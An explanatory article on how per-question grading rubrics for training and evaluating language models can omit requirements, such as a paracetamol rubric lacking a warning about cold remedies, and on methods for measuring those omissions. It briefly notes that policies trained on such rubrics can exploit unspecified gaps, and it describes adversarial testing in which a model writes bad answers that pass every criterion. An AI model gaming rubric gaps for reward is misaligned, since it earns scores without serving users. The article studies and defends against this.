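# Shared blind spots in AI grading rubrics: independent expert drafting, criteria from several model families, and adversarial testing

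## What is a rubric for a single question, and how can everyone who works on it miss the same thing?

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and over the past few years AI developers have used them too, first to grade large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and then to train those models. In training, each question usually has its own rubric. Each criterion is a requirement that an answer either meets or fails, and it usually has a numerical weight for how much it matters. A language model called the grader (or "verifier" or "judge" in some papers) reads the question and the answer, then marks each criterion as met or not met.

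*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric by four properties: explicit wording, a clear structure, distinct criteria, and criteria that a grader can check one by one with reproducible results. The number of criteria varies. For HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, has about 14 per question, according to *Autorubric* (2026). ResearcherBench's weights run from 1 for a nice-to-have detail to 3 for a core finding, and only 14% of its criteria have the top weight.

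### A rubric for a question about paracetamol

Suppose a user who weighs 50 kg asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) to take. The British health service's public guidance, *Paracetamol for adults*, gives a single dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least 4 hours between doses and no more than eight tablets (4 g) in 24 hours. The user's weight makes the question slightly tricky because adults under 50 kg may need less. The Irish health service's *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg* caps their single dose at 15 mg per kilogram. The standard dose still applies at exactly 50 kg, unless the person has another risk factor, such as dehydration or alcohol use disorder. In this example, the user has none.

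A sensible-looking rubric might then be this one, with illustrative weights:

| The answer… | Weight |
|---|---|
| gives a single dose of 500 mg to 1 g | 3 |
| tells the user to leave at least 4 hours between doses | 2 |
| gives a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours | 3 |

All three criteria are correct, but the rubric omits the NHS's advice to avoid taking paracetamol with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies, because the total dose can become dangerous. The US regulator, the FDA, counts more than 600 medicines that contain the drug, and the daily limit applies to all of them together. Many don't mention paracetamol in their names, including Lemsip and Benylin Day and Night, which are on the HSE's list of examples. A user who takes the full 4 g in tablets and adds a hot lemon cold remedy containing paracetamol has exceeded the limit while following the chatbot's answer exactly.

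### From marks to a score, and from a score to a reward

The score of an answer is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *k* is the number of criteria, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. An answer that gets the dose and the daily maximum right but forgets the interval scores (3 + 3) / 8 = 0.75. An answer that gets all three right scores 1, with or without a warning about cold remedies. Had somebody added that warning as a fourth criterion with a weight of 4, the answer without it would have scored 8/12, or 0.67.

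Scoring conventions differ when a rubric also lists faults, which carry negative weights. Suppose the paracetamol rubric had a further criterion, worth −4, for advising a double dose after a missed one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs, so an empty answer would get 4/12. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), a system for decisions about hospital patients, subtracts points for a fault and divides by the sum of the positive weights only, so an empty answer would get 0. The choice affects how training treats short and cautious answers. Neither method accounts for a requirement that nobody wrote down, because it is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

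Reinforcement learning uses the score to train a model. The model, called the policy, produces several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had GPT-4o-mini grade them, and updated the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the others in its group. Most methods also keep the policy from drifting too far. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual objective as maximising the expected rubric score minus a penalty for distance from a reference model.

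Grading answers in mathematics and programming doesn't require a rubric, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. No program can check answers this way for a question about a painkiller, a contract clause or the state of a research field, where a good answer has to do several things at once and many different answers are good. Older ways of grading these answers are cruder. Reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers tend to respond to length and formatting, and a rating from 1 to 10 comes without the reasons for it. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on such ratings.

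A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each question, which the researchers attributed to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires. How well the method works therefore depends on someone working out what matters for each question. Their medical training set has about 20,000 questions with 7 to 20 criteria each, or between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria in total. Paying experts to write that many by hand is too expensive, so language models now write most of the first drafts.

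### How an omission gets through the workflow

In the common workflow, a model drafts the rubric, an expert edits it, a grader applies it, and a policy trains on the scores. (Gunjal and colleagues used the model's rubrics without expert editing.) The missing warning about other medicines can go unnoticed at every step without anyone making what would normally count as a mistake.

The drafting model starts from the question and often a reference answer. The paracetamol question mentions a weight and asks for an amount, so the draft naturally covers doses and limits. It includes other medicines only if the reference answer mentions them or the model adds them itself. Some pipelines add a safeguard. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for medical consultations, gives the drafting model facts from clinical guidelines and has another model check that the draft covers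 the warning signs those guidelines require. This helps with the guideline material the system retrieves, but any other point still depends on the drafting model's own recall.

At the review stage, the expert sees a list of correct criteria. In Gong and colleagues' procedure, three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion and comment on its wording, and a criterion is kept if at least two vote for it. For *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that summarise clinical evidence, a script drafts the criteria, and in the planned review physicians mark each one *keep*, *edit*, *delete* or *unsure*. Neither procedure includes a step for adding a criterion. A careful physician can point out in a comment that cold remedies are missing, but every item on the form is about an existing criterion.

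Reviewers may seldom add criteria even when they can. Nagar and colleagues had two groups of clinicians edit model-written rubrics. The spine group marked 16.9% of criteria as not relevant, modified 3.4% and added 2.7%. The obesity group marked 6.0% as not relevant and added none. The drafts may have been close to complete, or people who start from a list may find it much easier to strike lines out than to notice what is missing. These percentages cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

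High approval rates are no better as evidence that a rubric is complete. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted HealthBench's physician-written rubrics for use in Japan. Specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch, but those figures cover only the criteria they were shown. Adapting an existing rubric is also much easier than writing a new one.

**Grading.** The grader marks only the rubric's three criteria. It may be a model that would mention cold remedies if a user asked it directly, but under criterion-by-criterion scoring it can't use that knowledge in the score. A more accurate grader has the same limit. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92.1% of criterion marks and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, but both figures cover only criteria that somebody had written. Gunjal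 and colleagues also tried a grader that reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall rating. In principle, this grader could mark an answer down for a fault that is not on the list, but only if it noticed the fault.

**Training.** Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the paracetamol question. All 16 have the three listed facts right, and five also warn about cold remedies. All 16 score 1. GRPO calculates advantage from score differences within the group, so the five better answers get none. Nothing else supplies the missing requirement either. In the CLR-voyance set-up, for instance, the policy never sees the rubric and receives only the final score. If the policy tended to give the warning before training, the penalty for drifting may help preserve that tendency, but the score will not. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that training can exploit what a rubric leaves unspecified.

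The final evaluation may not catch the problem, because developers often test the policy on new questions whose rubrics came from the same process. Those rubrics tend to have the same kinds of gaps, so the test score rises along with the training score.

### Missing criteria and loose criteria

The paracetamol rubric lacks a criterion altogether. A rubric can also contain the right criterion in wording so loose that a bad answer meets it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both faults. In its example of a missing criterion, the rubric requires only the capital of France, so an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. In its example of a loose criterion, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain, so an answer that describes the concept wrongly passes.

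Suppose a reviewer does think of other medicines and adds the criterion "mentions other medicines". An answer that ends with "ask your pharmacist if you take any other medicines" meets it, but many users who read that will think of their prescriptions and not of a cold and flu sachet they have at home. A more specific criterion would require the answer to tell the user not to combine the tablets with other products that contain paracetamol, and to give cold and flu remedies as an example.

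Both faults differ from a grader's error, in which the criterion is exact but the grader credits an answer that fails it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most frequent error of this sort was accepting an answer that met only one half of a two-part requirement. A stronger grader can fix many such errors, but a loose criterion needs rewording, and a missing criterion is the hardest of these faults to find by reading the rubric because somebody has to think of it.

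### Coverage, independent drafts and shared blind spots

To count what a rubric leaves out, researchers usually compare it with a reference rubric that experts wrote for the same question. Coverage is the share of the reference rubric's criteria that the other rubric also contains. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this rubric recall and computes it as *H*/*M*, where *M* is the number of reference criteria and *H* is the number of those with at least one match in the other rubric. If the reference rubric has the three paracetamol criteria plus the warning, the three-line draft has a coverage of 3/4, or 75%.

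Coverage has two limits. It counts every criterion equally, so a missing overdose warning lowers the figure no more than a missing remark about taking tablets with food. And it depends on the quality of the reference, so if the experts who wrote it also forgot about cold remedies, the three-line draft has 100% coverage. *Autorubric* notes that ResearcherBench uses "coverage" differently, for the score of an answer.

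An independent draft is a list of criteria that someone writes without seeing anyone else's list. Zhang and colleagues built their reference rubrics from such drafts. Two annotators worked separately, seeing the question but not the answers that the rubric would later be used to grade. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only criteria on which there was consensus. That rule removes idiosyncratic demands, but it can also remove a good requirement that only one annotator noticed.

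An expert who drafts a rubric independently is more likely to include requirements that a model left out. Suppose the drafting model omits one requirement in five, and an expert starting from a blank page would also omit one in five. If their omissions were unrelated, both would miss only one requirement in 25. But if the expert reads the model's draft first, anchoring (the pull of a first proposal on someone who has not yet formed their own view) makes the expert's list more like the model's, and the share that both miss can rise towards one in five.

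A shared blind spot is a requirement that the drafting model, the reviewer, the grader and the policy all miss, although any of them could have added it. The paracetamol warning becomes one if the draft omits it, the physician approves the draft, the grader does not penalise its absence, and the policy does not offer it unprompted. This can happen even if all four know the relevant fact. Most physicians know that cold remedies contain paracetamol, but the reviewer can still miss the warning if nothing prompts them to think of it.

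### Three remedies

One remedy is for the expert to draft a list of requirements before seeing the model's list. The rubric then combines both lists, so it can include requirements that the expert thought of and the model missed.

Another remedy is to replace the single drafting model with several from different model families, which have different developers and no shared training lineage. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which several leading models independently propose criteria and a later step merges them into a final checklist.

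The remaining remedy starts from answers instead of criteria. In the procedure of Yang and colleagues, a language model prompted as an attacker tries to write a bad answer that still meets every criterion. A model prompted as a judge, by default the same one, then confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair step revises the rubric until that answer loses points, and the search begins again on the new version.

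## How can missing criteria be detected and counted?

A remedy for missing criteria is hard to judge without counting the missing criteria before and after. Three methods compare a drafted rubric with an expert-written reference rubric. The first matches their criteria by meaning, the second correlates the scores they give, and the third edits an answer to suit one rubric and checks whether its score on the other changes. Capture-recapture, a method from biology, needs no reference rubric and estimates the total number of requirements from the overlap between two drafts.

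### Matching criteria by meaning

The most direct method is to look for each reference criterion in the draft and calculate the share found, which is the draft's coverage. Experts and models rarely word a requirement identically, so a language model usually decides whether two criteria match.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) did this for due diligence, the checks that lawyers run before a company signs a deal. The reference rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria and the pools of drafted criteria had 336 to 478, so checking every pair would have taken about 20,000 to 28,000 comparisons per task. Instead, an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, picked the six drafted criteria nearest to each reference criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol then decided whether any of the six stated the same requirement. The paper also measured precision, the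 share of drafted criteria that match something in the reference, by searching the reference for matches to each drafted criterion, using a different prompt. Precision matters because a very long list can cover most of a reference and still be useless as a rubric.

Other researchers use grades instead of a yes or no. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had a model rate the similarity of each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning). With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, recall *R*, precision *P* and their combination *F*<sub>1</sub> are

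$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s(c_i,\hat c_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, s(\hat c_j,c_i),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* are the *m* reference criteria, *ĉ<sub>j</sub>* are the *n* drafted ones and *s* is the similarity of a pair. Each criterion keeps only its best match.

Grades can make a gap look smaller than yes-or-no matching does. If the three-line paracetamol draft is compared with a reference that adds the warning about cold remedies, the three shared criteria get 9 each, and the warning gets perhaps a 3 because it resembles the criterion on the daily maximum. Recall is then (9 + 9 + 9 + 3) / 36 = 0.83, compared with 0.75 for yes-or-no matching, even though no criterion in the draft covers any part of the warning.

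A threshold turns the grades back into a count. A reference criterion counts as missing if its best match falls below the threshold. The count depends heavily on the threshold chosen. For one set of drafts, Dhole and Agichtein found 2.4% of the reference criteria missing at a similarity threshold of 0.1 and 41.2% at 0.2.

The wording of the matching prompt matters just as much. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts on the same rubrics. One counted two criteria as a match if knowing whether an answer meets one strongly indicates whether it meets the other. Another counted them as a match if changing an answer to meet the drafted criterion would also make it meet the expert one. The strictest required the drafted criterion to logically imply the expert one. Depending on the prompt, *F*<sub>1</sub> ranged from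 about 0.5 down to 0.1. The three models that drafted the rubrics differed by at most 0.04 on the graded version, so the choice of prompt mattered roughly ten times as much as the choice of drafting model.

A matching prompt can be too loose or too strict. A loose prompt might match "gives a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours" with "says that the 4 g limit covers every product containing paracetamol", which would hide the gap that matters. A strict prompt would reject that match, but it would also count many small differences in detail as missing criteria. Coverage figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies matched criteria in the same way. Having people check a sample of the matches would also help. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not do this, and their judge was the same model that had drafted the criteria.

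Matching has the advantage of identifying which criteria are missing. In one HealthBench question that Dhole and Agichtein examined, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, wrote 10. The model's list covers urgent transfer and warning signs, but omits raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth.

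The model's list also has a fault that matching can't detect. Five of its ten criteria carry negative weights, but all five describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. If the weights are applied literally, an answer that meets all ten criteria earns 17 points and loses 17. Matching compares the wording of criteria, not their weights, so this kind of fault shows up only when somebody uses the rubric to score answers.

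### Correlating the scores of two rubrics

In this method, a grader scores the same set of answers with both rubrics. If the draft is a good substitute for the reference, it should put the answers in much the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(s^{g}),\ \operatorname{rank}(s^{*})\big)$$

where *s<sup>g</sup>* are the scores from the drafted rubric and *s*<sup>\*</sup> those from the reference. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

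The scored answers can come from different questions or from the same one. Dhole and Agichtein used one physician-written answer for each of 300 HealthBench questions. Scores from rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples had a correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. When the model first saw rubrics for similar questions, the correlation rose to 0.55. The average score was −0.04 under the rubrics written without examples and 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics, possibly in part because some weights had the wrong sign.

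Rubrics can score better on matching but worse on correlation. When Dhole and Agichtein used reinforcement learning to train the model to write rubrics more like the physicians', *F*<sub>1</sub> rose from 0.52 to 0.55 while the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

For finding omissions, correlation has a serious weakness. Suppose four answers to the paracetamol question get these scores, with all criteria weighted equally:

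| Answer | Draft (3 criteria) | Reference (4 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, interval, maximum and warning | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| Dose, interval and maximum | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Dose and maximum | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Dose only | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The correlation is 0.95, although the draft lacks the warning. Without the first answer, no answer in the set would mention cold remedies, and the correlation would be exactly 1. A criterion that every answer fails lowers all the reference scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. So when the models that write the answers overlook the same requirement as the model that drafted the rubric, this method gives the draft a perfect result.

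Skalnes and colleagues also found that the correlation changed with the choice of answering models, although the order of the three rubric-writing models stayed fairly stable. Physicians' answers aren't a safe standard either. The researchers compared them with answers that a model had written to satisfy a different question's rubric. Those answers should have been poor, but the physician's answer scored higher on HealthBench's own expert rubrics only about 60% of the time.

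### Interventional transfer: editing an answer to suit one rubric

Correlation uses existing answers. Skalnes and colleagues instead edited the answers, a method they call interventional transfer. They reasoned that if two rubrics measure the same thing, an edit that makes an answer pass or fail one rubric should have a similar effect on the other.

They took 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes, and left out the hardest subset. Three models wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the physicians' version: the open models Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Anthropic's Opus-5. The procedure then had four steps:

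1. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, answered the question.
2. Gemini 3.8 Flash marked the answer against both rubrics, taking the majority of three attempts for each criterion.
3. GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answer as little as possible so that it met every criterion in one of the rubrics or, in a separate run, failed every one.
4. Gemini marked the edited answer against the other rubric.

For an edit that makes the answer pass the model-written rubric, the result is

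$$Q^{+}=\frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit}-\text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria failed before}}$$

with the counts added up over all the questions. For an edit that makes the answer fail, the formula is the net number of expert criteria lost, divided by the number met before. Swapping the roles of the rubrics gives two more measures.

Suppose an answer to the paracetamol question has the dose and the daily maximum but lacks the interval and the warning about cold remedies. Editing it to pass the three-line draft adds the interval. The answer now meets three of the four reference criteria instead of two, so *Q*<sup>+</sup> is (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5. If the answer had included the interval from the start, it would already pass the draft without edits, and *Q*<sup>+</sup> would be 0.

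Editing answers to fail one rubric changed their results on the other far more than editing them to pass. Answers edited to fail the model-written rubric lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had met, and those edited to fail the expert rubric lost 40–65% of the model-written criteria they had met. Answers edited to meet every criterion from Opus-5 gained only 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed, a statistically significant gain. The gains for Qwen and DeepSeek were not significantly above zero. Opus-5's gain was significantly larger than Qwen's but not DeepSeek's, so the experiment doesn't show that Opus-5 writes the best training targets of the three.

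Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to change whether they met one model-written criterion at a time. When the edit made an answer meet a criterion it had failed, the result on the expert rubric stayed the same for 82–87% of criteria. When the edit made an answer fail a criterion it had met, the result stayed the same for only 47–57%. The model and physicians seem to agree most on what a strong model's answer already contains, and much less on what it lacks. This is a problem for training, which is supposed to add what is missing.

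Part of the asymmetry may come from the edits themselves. Making an answer fail a whole rubric changed about 280 to 340 words on average and left the answer at 42–62% of its original length, while making it pass changed only about 80 to 120 words. Cutting half of an answer would lower its score on almost any sensible rubric. The pattern also did not appear when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20 wrote the answers.

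The small gains seem to conflict with the results of Gunjal and colleagues, who raised HealthBench scores by training on model-written rubrics. The models' initial abilities may explain much of the difference. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that still missed many basic points, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra probably makes most of those points already. Training can also change a model's answers in ways that a minimal edit can't.

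The method finds gaps best when applied to one expert criterion at a time. For example, a model edits an answer until it meets the criterion on cold remedies. If no criterion in the draft then changes from failed to met, the draft doesn't reward that warning. Unlike score correlation, this works even if none of the original answers has the warning. But it is laborious, because each criterion needs its own edit and a new round of marking, and it relies on one model to make clean edits and another to mark them correctly.

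### Capture-recapture: estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists who want to know how many animals live in an area catch some, mark them and release them. Later they make a second catch and count the marked animals in it. If most are marked, the first catch must have included most of the population. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, give the basic formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

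$$\hat N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of animals in both.

For a rubric, each independent draft counts as one catch. Suppose an expert lists 12 criteria and a model lists 15, with 9 on both lists. The model listed 9 of the expert's 12 criteria, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the criteria the rubric needs, its 15 are 75% of an estimated total of 20 (12 × 15 / 9). The combined list has 12 + 15 − 9 = 18 criteria, so about two are missing from both drafts.

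The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Douglas Chapman's standard correction for small samples gives 19.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 16 to 23. The drafts already contain 18 criteria, so anywhere from zero to five may be missing.

Now suppose two models draft 15 criteria each and have 14 in common. The estimate is 15 × 15 / 14, or about 16, with a narrow interval of about 15.5 to 16.6. The combined list also has 16 criteria, so nothing seems to be missing. But the figures would be the same if there were 20 requirements and both models overlooked the same four.

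The formula underestimates the number of requirements when drafters think alike, because a large overlap makes their lists look nearly complete. If each model found 75% of the 20 requirements independently, about 11 criteria would be on both lists. In the example, the second model finds 14 of the 15 criteria on the first model's list, or 93%, but only 75% of all requirements. This lowers the estimate from 20 to about 16 (20 × 0.75 / 0.93). Models that learned from much the same text may well overlap like this, as may a model and an expert who reads its draft before writing.

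The estimate can be too low even when the drafters never communicate, because some requirements are more obvious than others. Suppose both drafters always list ten obvious requirements, and each has a 20% chance of thinking of each of ten obscure ones. On average, each lists 12 criteria, with about 10.4 in common, and the estimate is about 14 when the true total is 20.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the expert lists mostly clinical criteria and the model lists mostly communication criteria, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. An unnecessary criterion on just one list also raises it. If three of the model's 15 criteria in the first example were unnecessary, removing them would lower the estimate from 20 to 12 × 12 / 9 = 16.

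Capture-recapture also requires matching criteria by meaning to count the overlap, so any problems with the matching affect the estimate. If a stricter judge had found 6 common criteria instead of 9, the estimated total would be 30 and the number missing would rise from two to nine. Theodoro (2026) had a similar problem in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which used records from several incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions. In one simulated test, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions 95% of the time with exact record numbers, but 40% of the time when the program matched records by what the action did.

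### What happened when software engineers tried it

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain in a program or document. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed adding artificial defects before testing and counting how many the tester found. This worked poorly because artificial defects tend to be easier to find than real ones. In 1973, S. L. Basin instead compared the defects two testers found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that researchers extended the idea in 1992 to inspections, in which several people check the same document for defects.

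Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, each working separately. Briand and colleagues combined the inspectors' results to simulate teams of two to six, then compared the method's estimates with the true totals.

Most estimates were too low. With two inspectors, three of the estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. With three inspectors, the same estimators were still 28–34% too low. Other estimators came closer on average but were sometimes far too high. The researchers concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Most later studies in the review by Ahrefors and colleagues recommended it too, though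 the review also found too little practical experience with the method.

Briand and colleagues tried measuring how far the estimates fell short on past documents and scaling new ones up to match, but found that this did not work for small teams. The median error came close to zero, but the estimates were still far too low for some documents and were now too high for others. With two inspectors, scaling up the jackknife estimates also increased their variance 3.7-fold. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had more success in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. They separated the defects that many inspectors found from those that few found, then made an estimate for each group. One way of dividing the defects improved the estimates but still left them too low, and another made them too high.

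These inspectors worked separately, so copying can't explain the low estimates. The likely cause is that some defects were harder for everyone to find. The method did worst with only two inspectors, and a rubric written by one expert and one model has only two drafters. These studies didn't count rubric criteria, so the size of the error could be different for rubrics, but it is safer to read an estimated total as a minimum.

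The statisticians' estimators for more than two lists usually have the same bias. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies one of them to items sampled from language models:

$$\hat N=S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

where *S* is the number of distinct items found, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number found once and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number found twice. If several drafts contain 20 distinct criteria, of which six are in one draft only and five are in exactly two, the estimate is 22.5. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound.

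Adding more lists helps only if they don't all miss the same items. In Theodoro's main experiment, the same outages hit both of the system's activity logs, and the two logs together missed an average of about 56 actions per run. An estimate from their overlap fell short by 54, recovering almost none of the missing actions. Its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the system's final state after the agent had finished, raised this to 269 runs. The closest equivalent for a rubric would be to add an expert's independent draft instead of another model's.

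### Requirements that no source lists

All four methods miss a sufficiently obscure requirement. Matching can't reveal a requirement that the reference also lacks. Score correlation and interventional transfer use the same reference, so neither gives an answer credit for meeting such a requirement. Capture-recapture doesn't need a reference, but a requirement that neither drafter would ever list adds nothing to *n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub> or *m*. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that its own estimates cover what a particular sampling process has not yet produced, but exclude anything that no process could ever find.

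## How much do model-written rubrics leave out?

Model-written rubrics contain between 26% and 85% of the criteria experts write, depending on the estimate. The low estimates come from a test with strict matching and mostly short, general questions, while the high ones come from legal tasks in which the model could read the documents the criteria were based on.

### How many of the experts' criteria models find

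RubricBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues whose recall formula appeared earlier, contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the one people preferred. The pairs come from existing collections and cover chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. The researchers kept only pairs that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident.

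Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, wrote the human rubrics. They worked from independent drafts, and a senior reviewer kept what both drafts had in common. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, and most rubrics have four to six of them. Annotators could include requirements that a question implies but doesn't state. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

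Zhang and colleagues then tried five published methods of prompting a model to write a rubric. CheckEval covered the largest share of the human criteria, 53.8%, followed by OpenRubric (47.5%), Auto-Rubric (40.4%), RocketEval (35.4%) and TICK (26.3%). CheckEval starts from broad criteria that people chose, which may explain its lead. The paper does not name the model that wrote these rubrics, but the researchers ran the same methods on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash in their accuracy tests.

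CheckEval's model-written rubrics averaged 14.6 criteria, roughly three times as many as a typical human rubric, and more than two thirds of those criteria matched nothing the annotators wrote. But the matching was strict, since a model's criterion counted only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one. Qwen3-30B-A3B made these decisions and agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200.

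A newer small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did about as well in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where it wrote rubrics for 1,500 questions from HealthBench and RubricBench. Its rubrics' coverage was 52% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the matches and 42% when Llama-3.1-405B did. Having the model break each question into a tree of topics before writing criteria raised these figures to 57% and 44%.

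GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did far better on the due-diligence tasks of Karkehabadi and colleagues. From a single request, it produced 85% of the lawyers' criteria for vendor checks, 84% for industry analyses and 66% for a governance review, an average of 78%. But the test had only four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself judged whether its criteria matched the lawyers'. The tasks also gave the model more help than RubricBench does. A RubricBench question is often only a line or two long, so the writer has to draw most of the requirements from general knowledge, whereas a due-diligence task comes with 5 to 17 documents that contain many of the facts used as criteria. The higher coverage could be due to the newer model, the documents or the looser matching, and these studies don't separate the three.

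### What the gaps do to grading

RubricBench tests whether the missing criteria affect grades by comparing the same grader's accuracy with no rubric, a rubric it wrote itself, and the human rubric. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the grader picks the answer that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%, and some graders score lower because the pairs are deliberately misleading.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
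|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All the graders except DeepSeek-v3.2 gained only 2 to 7 points from writing their own rubric. Switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points for every grader. People were also less accurate with a model's rubric. On a sample of 100 pairs, two annotators were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's.

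Generating more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria taken at random from each human rubric. A model that omits a requirement from one rubric seems likely to omit it from the others too.

Part of the gap comes from unnecessary criteria rather than omissions. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each criterion was, and 17.9% of the model-written criteria got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. An unnecessary criterion can make a grader prefer the wrong answer even when the rubric also contains the right criteria. Asking a model for better criteria doesn't fix this. On 750 of the RubricBench pairs, Qian and colleagues got an average accuracy of 48.1% with plainly prompted rubrics and 48.4% after telling the model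 to write valid criteria that separate good answers from bad. The graders were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Every model in the table now has a successor. Tests of newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol on legal documents and Opus-5 in the interventional-transfer study, compared the models' rubrics with experts' rubrics but did not repeat this accuracy test.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested self-written rubrics with two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each model to pick the better of two answers, then gave it a rubric written by the same model without that training. With the rubrics, average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3. Most rubrics barely changed the grader's confidence in the right answer.

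The average combines large gains and large losses. Kawabata and Sugawara took 300 questions for which the model had written at least one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and one that it rated bad. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.7% with the good rubrics and fell to 49.3% with the bad ones. Tulu3's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 58.5% with the good rubrics and fell to 39.6% with the bad ones. These figures probably overstate how much a developer could gain by picking good rubrics, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one, which requires knowing which answer is right.

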